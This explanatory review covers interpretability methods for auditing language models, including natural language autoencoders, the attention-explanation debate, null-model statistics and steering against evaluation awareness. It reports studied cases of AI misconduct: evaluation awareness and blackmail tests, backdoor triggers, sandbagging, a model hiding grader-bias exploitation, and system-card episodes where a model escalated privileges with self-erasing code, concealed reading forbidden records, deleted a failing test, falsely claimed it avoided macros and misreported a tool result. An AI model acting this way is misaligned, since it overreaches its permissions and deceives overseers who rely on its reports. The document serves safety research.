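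However, it does not establish this. The activation may resemble the "fake" template because the model is about to write the word, or because the word is common in that kind of text. The template for "test" also averages over "this is a test" and "this is not a test", so a high similarity shows that the subject is present but not what the model represents about it. Adding a baseline input makes the comparison more informative, since activations from any transcript about hacking may resemble the same templates.

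### How natural language autoencoders work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in full sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The researchers work at Anthropic and used the method on its Claude models.

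1. The researchers run the model on a text and record the activation $h$ at one position, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The researchers insert $h$ in place of one token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives the paragraphs, but not $h$ or the original text, and produces its own list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.
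4. Training rewards the verbaliser according to how close $\hat{h}$ is to $h$, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The verbaliser's basic reward is the squared distance between the two lists, with a minus sign:

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of −0.08, while one that leads to (1, 0) gets −0.80. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that got higher rewards.

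The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

A fresh copy of a language model writes nonsense when given an activation as input, because it has never received one before. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many passages. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6 to 0.8.

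The reward does not depend on whether a description is true. If a passage concerns one Korean king and the verbaliser outputs the name of another from the same dynasty, the reconstructor may still produce nearly the right numbers, and the verbaliser gets nearly the full reward. The two models could even develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The summaries and a penalty that limits how far the verbaliser can drift during training keep the output readable.

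The summaries may also influence what the descriptions contain. The prompt gave Opus 4.5 each passage, without the activation, and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases, and it may be partly why the descriptions often read like reports of thoughts.

### Tests of the descriptions

Nobody knows everything that an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could expect it to contain particular information. Descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 verbaliser's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results do not show that reading activations reveals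 anything the text doesn't.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These changes would have destroyed a code hidden in word choice or order, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning.

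False statements are a bigger problem. The descriptions often contain claims about the original text that are plainly wrong, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. In one case, a passage discussed Korean historical records, and the description named a particular source that the passage did not mention. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims against the text, and found three patterns:

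- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.
- True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

They therefore advise looking for repeated themes and treating single details with suspicion. This advice is sensible, but it is based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. It may not hold for claims about what the model is planning or has recognised, the claims investigators most want to verify. A wrong idea can also recur, because the same verbaliser describes every token.

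Compute also limits the method. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents often write far more than that, so the investigator has to choose which tokens to describe.

### Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, where the answer was in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

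Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. This is the most convincing of the cases because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model, which could easily have been wrong.

In another case, the model gave a false report. A user asked it to use a code tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this account, with the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where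 the model gave its answer. The researchers interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, but the graph cannot confirm this interpretation.

Researchers can also use the method to change a model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 a standing instruction containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, though the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. But the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

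The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the steering direction comes from the edit. A description that mentioned the reward by mistake could have produced much the same direction and the same change in behaviour.

### Checking readings of evaluation awareness

NLA descriptions often suggest that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't mention one. One safety test checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of one of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

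Researchers cannot directly verify whether the model took the scenario for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a test easier or harder to recognise and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they described 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found a reference to evaluation in any of the descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

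The researchers first compared awareness of being tested in tests and in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions, and under 1% in real conversations. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

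For the second check, the researchers steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The rate rose and fell accordingly, even on tests where the model never mentioned evaluation. For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

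These checks make it hard to dismiss the readings as noise. But comparing tests with real use and rewriting the prompts both change the text as well as what the model might conclude from it, so a verbaliser that reported only "this looks like a benchmark question" would produce the same pattern. Steering changes the activations directly, but it adds a signal about testing to the same activation that the verbaliser then describes. Together, the three results show that the descriptions track something about tests in the activations, but they don't establish whether it amounts to a belief.

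The researchers acknowledge that the rates mean little on their own. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, a rule that requires only one mention in 50 descriptions would count about 5% of transcripts as aware through such errors alone. The rule can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions mentioned them, and even tokens next to a written suspicion had descriptions with no sign of it.

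Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 report on the model's tests, compares the descriptions with a probe. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, most of them unspoken. The rate in internal coding work was about 0.3%. The probe agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic reasonably has more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged, but the weak agreement means that at least one method often misses what the other measures.

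### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who does not know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to behave badly. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the models that grade AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Those earlier researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

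AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model, and succeeded if they discovered that its odd behaviours were attempts to exploit known biases in graders. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as an instance of a known grading bias.

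This is an improvement on a task where other tools almost always failed, but agents with an NLA still failed about six times out of seven. The NLA helped them connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, but did not significantly help them find more behaviours. When the agents could search only the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the NLA gave no further benefit.

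The winning descriptions may also reflect what the verbaliser had already learned. The NLA's own training data did not contain the Oxford documents, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model, which had learned from them. Given an activation about chocolate, it might have retrieved the study from its own weights. Such a description would still help an auditor by revealing what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that the activation contained the motive at that moment. A verbaliser made from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have been a useful comparison.

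### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card contains the most detailed published account of internal states during rule-breaking by a leading model. Anthropic read these states with a verbaliser and sparse autoencoder features. A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, so "strategic manipulation" means only that the feature responds to texts the researchers would describe that way. The rule-breaking episodes come from early versions of the model.

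Anthropic found some of them by monitoring training. It flagged a transcript if the highest activation of any chosen feature was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Each feature would therefore flag about one in 100 transcripts similar to that set, whatever the model had done. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, removed groups in which the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction, and had people review the most worrying groups. In one remaining group, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its work would be scored.

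The card describes two cover-ups in detail. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to make a configuration file run code with higher privileges. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. While it ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser's output included "cleanup to avoid detection".

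The internal evidence contradicts the innocent explanation in the comment. But the model had already called its plan "sneaky", and code that erases itself often appears in texts about malware, so the features could be responding to the code. The card does not report whether the same features are active in a matched case without wrongdoing, such as when a user asks for a temporary change that cleans up after itself.

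The transcript of the second cover-up contains a partial baseline. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. Later, as the model widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

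Here the features mostly confirm the transcript, because the model wrote openly that its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight". They are more informative about the search, where it is unclear from the text alone whether the model meant to find the answer. But the absence of a feature is weak evidence. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken. Descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, but no feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder had never learned such a feature, and it may also never have learned whatever feature a deliberate search would have activated.

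In a better example of unwritten reasoning, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of small program. It used them anyway and added an unused line to its script stating that it had not. Its text never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser described the line as a trick and a signal to potential checkers. Anthropic did not test whether this unwritten reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

Features and descriptions can also suggest different explanations. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, so the model planned to leave a place where the user could add it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser's description, however, indicated that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting round a check, but not any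 judgement that doing so was wrong. An investigator with only the features might have reported deliberate concealment.

For destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic compared the steps just before the action with a more closely matched baseline, the steps before the model paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and directions for negative emotions were less active. Consistent with this, steering with directions such as "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering with directions such as "paranoia" made them rarer.

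Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that these directions represent anything like emotions. They may track situations that people describe in emotional language, such as having a clear path to the goal or running out of options. The card does not report emotion directions for the two cover-ups, and Peiris proposes measuring them there. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor that relied on emotion directions would miss concealment.

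## Whether an internal difference shows the cause

A concealment feature that is active during a cover-up may have helped to cause it, or it may be a side effect of a decision the model had already made or a response to the kind of text the model was writing. Sceptics argue that researchers find internal differences so easily, and in so many places, that finding one is weak evidence about causes. An early version of this argument concerned attention weights, and later versions also cover probes, circuits and steering.

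### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined the then-common practice of displaying a model's attention weights as a heat map and treating the highlighted words as the reason for its output. Their main models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word (here in both directions) and produces a list of numbers for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these lists, and the model predicts from that average. In one negative film review, the word "waste" in "what a waste of time" received most of the attention, and it looks like a good reason for a negative verdict.

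Jain and Wallace reasoned that if such maps explain predictions, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words and asks whether both rankings put the same one first:

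$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four words make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, tau is 0.33. Jain and Wallace found similar values on film reviews, where attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On forum posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other considerably better on nearly every dataset, so the low figures for attention are not just noise.

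Attention did much better in a simpler network that processes each word on its own before averaging, with a tau of about 0.65 on film reviews. In a recurrent network, the list of numbers at "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer onwards.

The other test changed only the attention weights. If the heat map shows why the model reached its verdict, a very different map should change the verdict. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text at random 100 times. For the "waste" review, the median shuffle moved the output by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, they could move the attention from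 "waste" to "was" with almost no effect on the output, yet the two words cannot both be the main reason for the verdict.

In one exception, changing a model's attention did change its prediction when the model had correctly identified diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are near-certain indicators of the disease. An attacker designs a backdoor trigger to be the same kind of indicator, so attention may be a better guide to backdoors than to jailbreaks, whose effect can be spread over several paragraphs.

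Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but not the second. A model computes its attention weights with components that it learned together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had bypassed those components. They had also picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review in the data has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings lead to the same result. A second explanation also does not make the first one false.

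Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though their attention could not differ as much from the original's as in the earlier search. They also tested whether attention was needed at all by giving every word the same weight. This reduced the F1 score only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the news articles from further tests, since attention can hardly explain predictions the model makes almost as well without it.

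In one test, they transferred the weights from one model to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
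| Taken from the imitator | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original model's weights were more useful than the ones the simple network learned, while the imitator's were harmful on film reviews and of little use on diabetes notes. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words matter, but the original prediction did not necessarily depend on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They concede that their imitators should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. The two papers disagree on that point much less than their titles suggest.

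Later papers mostly addressed different questions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention, when gradients and similar methods exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention-based explanations helped people trust and rely on a model appropriately, using only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of importance. They concluded that attention fails as an explanation even on these tasks, but this finding is about human users, not causes. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged that the debate was unlikely to be resolved soon.

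Researchers still don't agree on whether an internal difference shows the cause of a behaviour in general, but investigators rarely need a general answer. They can test whether any one of a large transformer's thousand or more attention heads matters on a given prompt by removing it, as Lyu did with the heads whose attention drifted to a trigger.

### Weight and influence

A heat map can also mislead because it shows only the attention weights, while a head's output depends just as much on the tokens' values. Suppose a suspected trigger has a weight of 0.87 and a value of 0.1, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.13 and each have a value of 3. The trigger contributes 0.87 × 0.1 = 0.087, and the other tokens contribute 0.13 × 3 = 0.39. The heat map would show almost nothing except the trigger, yet about 82% of the head's output comes from the other tokens.

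In a real model, each token's value is a long list of numbers, so an investigator would compare the size and direction of each token's contribution. This takes little extra computing, but Hung and colleagues' focus score uses only the attention weights. If a head's share of attention on the user's instruction falls from 0.70 to 0.20, its output may change a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the values of the tokens that gained attention. Even a large change in one head's output may not affect the answer, because later layers can leave it unused, cancel it or make up for it through self-repair.

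An attention heat map can also fail to show a real cause. In the French backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced, the trigger's information reached the last position by layer 7, so a heat map of layer 20 could show no attention to the trigger even though the trigger was determining the answer.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and some worse ones.

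The paper describes an experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had never been trained. 300 film reviews were run through this network, and its activations were tested for correlations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

At a threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false correlations, which a standard correction for multiple tests would remove. The probe succeeds because a network with random weights scrambles its input without erasing it. Reviews containing "awful" still produce different activations from reviews containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. The information it uses comes entirely from the reviews.

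The letters "tq" in a trigger would change the activations of almost any network, backdoored or not. A probe that recognises triggered inputs may therefore be detecting only the trigger's text. Some features in Gaperon's attention outputs separated triggered prompts from the rest perfectly but had no effect on the language of the answer, and these features may have encoded little more than that text.

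*Dead Salmons* proposes a test. The investigator applies the method to the real network and to $B$ randomised copies, counts how many copies score at least as well, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the real network, and probes on seven of 100 randomised copies do as well or better. Then $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08. A probe on a network that has learned nothing would reach 80% accuracy about 8% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it looks when compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

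The test covered three published kinds of finding, with 100 randomised copies for each. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better than those on the copies only in the middle layers. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The initial embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network did clearly better than the copies, which supports a much more modest version of the claim that it computes something about geography.

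BERT plainly does learn about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. With only 1,000 sentences, the test was probably too weak to confirm that advantage, so the sentiment finding is unproven but has not been shown to be false.

The paper describes a fully random network as a low bar, and argues more broadly that researchers should state which of many possible alternatives they are testing against. Shuffling the labels, as Noël did with a published direction for evaluation awareness, tests whether the method would have returned a similar score for a meaningless distinction. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block contributes anything. In work on backdoors, a clean copy of the same model is a far stricter alternative than a random network, because it processes language normally and lacks only the backdoor.

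Some researchers reply that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper answers that most of the fixes so far, such as limiting how complex a probe can be, are statistical remedies that the field has rediscovered one at a time. Testing against a null model also takes little computation, because shuffling labels requires no retraining of the model and 20 random copies are enough to get $p$ down to 1/21, just under 5%. The paper exempts exploratory work. An investigator can look through features for hypotheses without a null model, but needs one before presenting a hypothesis as the cause of an incident.

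### Several mechanisms that fit the same data

More data and stricter thresholds do not help us choose between two explanations that predict exactly the same results. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out one answer. *Dead Salmons* argues that most interpretability questions, as researchers usually pose them, are not identifiable, for two reasons.

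One problem is underspecification, where the data fit more than one explanation. For example, a probe meant to detect jailbreaks might learn to detect long prompts instead if its training data fit both explanations equally well. Researchers can address this by restricting the explanations they consider or by collecting data for which the explanations predict different results.

The other is overdetermination, where a network has more than one mechanism that would produce the behaviour by itself. The paper gives a minimal example that can easily be adapted to a backdoor. Heads A and B each output 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the model gives the planted response if either head outputs 1. An investigator proposes a circuit, sets every head outside it to 0, and checks whether the model still behaves as before with and without the trigger. A circuit containing only head A passes,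 as does one containing only head B or one containing both.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here there are two, and nothing favours one over the other. Two teams could each publish a faithful, minimal circuit that shares no components with the other's. A further experiment distinguishes the two circuits by setting one head to 1 on an input without a trigger. In the table, 1 means that the planted response appears.

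| Input and intervention | Real model | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No trigger, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trigger, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No trigger, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are the insertion half of activation patching, and only the theory that both heads matter matches all four rows. More runs of only the first two rows would not have settled which theory was right.

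This works because the example has only two heads and everybody knows which experiments to run. In a large model, a backup may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which combination of changes would expose it. Also, even if one hypothesis scores highly, an incompatible one that nobody has tested might score highly too.

*Dead Salmons* accepts that a network runs one particular computation, even when the evidence fits several explanations. It argues that a researcher who wants the true mechanism needs evidence that singles it out, and should otherwise report every explanation that fits. That is often enough for security. A developer who learns that either of two heads is sufficient for a behaviour knows to disable both, whereas a developer told only about head A would disable that one and the repair would fail.

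### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The sceptics' case matters more if it applies to interventions as well as to probes and heat maps, because interventions are supposed to establish causes. The hardest test so far comes from studies of whether models behave well because they recognise safety tests.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had become increasingly aware of evaluations during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that Anthropic's researchers then selected features that had become much more active during alignment training, many of them connected with tests. They steered against some of these features by subtracting their directions from the activations while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour then became more common on some of Anthropic's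 tests.

Reading a feature shows only that a signal is present. Here the researchers weakened the signal and the behaviour changed, which suggests that recognising a test was part of the reason for the good behaviour. But steering pushes the model's activations to values they might not otherwise take. The conclusion holds only if the behaviour changed because the push was towards "this is not a test", and a push of the same size in some other direction would not have had the same effect.

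### The bookshelf vector

The Model Transparency team at AISI, which Joseph Bloom leads, examined this in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*. Anthropic's models are closed to outsiders, so the team used GLM-5, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, and followed the version of the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the post, sets out the procedure:

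1. Write two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "This is a safety evaluation" and "This is a real deployment".
2. Run the model on each and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength, positive or negative, and add it at all layers while the model responds to a test scenario.

The scenario was a version of the blackmail test Anthropic uses. The team also gave the steered model maths problems and tool-use tasks to check that steering had not simply broken it.

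For comparison, the team made vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". The bookshelf vector changed how often GLM-5 used blackmail about as much as a vector made from the contrast between evaluation and deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not use blackmail and often wrote that it was being tested.

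Strengthening a vector did not always increase its effect, and sometimes reversed it. One vector could make the model mention evaluation less often and also behave better when it did not mention evaluation. If unspoken suspicion of being evaluated were all that kept the model from misbehaving, one would expect it to behave worse in those cases.

The formula for randomised networks shows roughly how such controls affect the strength of a claim. Suppose researchers compare an evaluation vector with 19 unrelated vectors of the same size. If the evaluation vector has a larger effect than all of them, $p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. If four of the unrelated vectors have at least as large an effect, $p$ is 5/20, or 0.25, and the evaluation vector's effect does not look unusual, even if it raised the blackmail rate from 10% to 60%.

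This undermines the inference from "steering with the evaluation vector changed the behaviour" to "the model's awareness of being evaluated controls the behaviour". It also undermines the use of steering to estimate how badly a model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it, an estimate that matters to developers. A steered model that blackmails more often may no longer suspect a test, or the steering may have slightly damaged it. A comparison with only one or two control vectors would not have revealed the problem, since some unrelated vectors may have little effect.

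Evaluation awareness may still matter, because the bookshelf vector may have changed it by accident. The top-shelf direction made GLM-5 say that it was being tested. If both vectors act through evaluation awareness, the control is contaminated and the theory could still be right. Researchers could check this by removing the component that the bookshelf vector shares with the evaluation direction and running the test again. If the effect disappeared, that would suggest evaluation awareness was the cause, but if it remained, something else would have to be producing it. According to Smith, the AISI researchers think that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but they want more work before anyone relies on them in a safety claim.

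A comment on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* shows a related separation on a small scale. Its author took two vectors, one for who evaluates the answer and one for the criterion, and removed what they shared. The model's power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 42 with the evaluator vector, 13 with the criterion vector, and 24 with a vector of random numbers. The author calls the analysis rushed, and a single random vector can't show how much the effects of such vectors vary. Random vectors are also a lenient control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they seldom point in a direction the model uses. A contrast between two real sentences, even on an unrelated topic such as bookshelves, is much more likely to do so.

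### Evidence from models with a known answer

Steering looks more reliable in models whose behaviour the researchers arranged themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The model learned to do this, and a steering vector then made it write code during an evaluation as though it were deployed. The researchers know the right answer in this case, and the effect is specific. General damage to the model might make its code worse, but there is no obvious reason it would restore exactly the model's deployment habits.

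*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that puts a marker in its output when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Steering vectors changed how often the marker appeared, but less effectively than plain text did. Adding a line to the model's instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Adding a line that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Anyone can also read a text intervention, although the model may not believe it. Hobbhahn describes an experiment of this kind on real misbehaviour, in which changing a model's written reasoning about being evaluated changed how often it acted covertly. The effect was clear, but he does not know why it was only partial.

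Two smaller studies suggest that the directions from which one can read a behaviour often do not control it. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a two-by-two design that separated prompt format from evaluation. The resulting direction detected, with an AUROC of about 0.81, whether a prompt was framed as an evaluation. It did not detect sandbagging, which the author wanted to explain.

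In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time on the same prompt, so differences in the prompt cannot explain the choice. The decision was visible in the activations, but steering along the direction that revealed it had little useful effect. Steering along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" could raise or lower the rate of blackmail. This might suggest that desperation drives blackmail in this model, but given the AISI result, one would first need to test whether an unrelated vector, such as one for bookshelves, has a similar effect.

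Researchers can also keep the vector and change the task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) injected concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything. Injections might simply make a model more likely to say yes, so the researchers also injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The rate of "yes" did not rise. A similar test for blackmail would apply the evaluation vector in situations where whether the model thinks it is being tested should not matter. If the vector changed the model's choices there just as much, its effect on blackmail would have little to do with tests.

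A study without such controls can still be sound if it claims less. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered open models along directions for personality traits. It acknowledges that it did not test random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, or a systematic series of negative steering strengths. It therefore presents its results as facts about behaviour and makes no claim about mechanisms.

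### Judging a method by whether it helps

Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered the sceptics a different answer in December 2025, arguing that researchers should spend less effort on proving that they have found a network's true mechanism and should judge a method by whether it helps on a task whose answer they can check. One such task is testing whether a trigger sets off a backdoor. Another is finding out why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, which researchers traced to examples in the training data. They can see that the NLA descriptions were useful there without settling whether they were faithful, even though the descriptions often confabulated.

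By this standard, the bookshelf result is a problem only for someone trying to explain why the model had not resorted to blackmail. A tester who just wants to know whether a model is capable of blackmail under some disturbance can use any vector that elicits it.

*Dead Salmons* shares much of this pragmatism, but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no null model and no measure of uncertainty. For example, a probe that recognises jailbreaks by their length will score as useful whenever the jailbreaks in the benchmark are long. The benchmark also has to include simple methods for comparison, such as the search of the training data that made the NLA redundant in the auditing game.

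The larger difficulty is that investigators of a real incident usually have no known answer to check an explanation against. If a model attacked a server once, nobody can look up why. Investigators have to rely on a method because it worked on cases with known answers, most of which researchers constructed for the purpose. A planted habit of writing type hints, for example, may be much simpler inside the network than whatever produced the attack. Success on such cases is a good reason to use a method and take its results seriously, but investigators still need to test the particular explanation it produces.

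### Controls for a causal claim

Each of the following controls addresses a different way in which an internal difference can mislead.

| Control | What else could explain the finding |
|---|---|
| Matched inputs | The runs differ in length, topic, format or a rare word |
| Random and unrelated directions of the same size | Any push would have changed the behaviour |
| A randomised network | The method finds a signal in any network that receives these inputs |
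| Patching in both directions | The component is one of several routes, or only part of one |
| Fresh data | The researchers picked the luckiest of many candidates |

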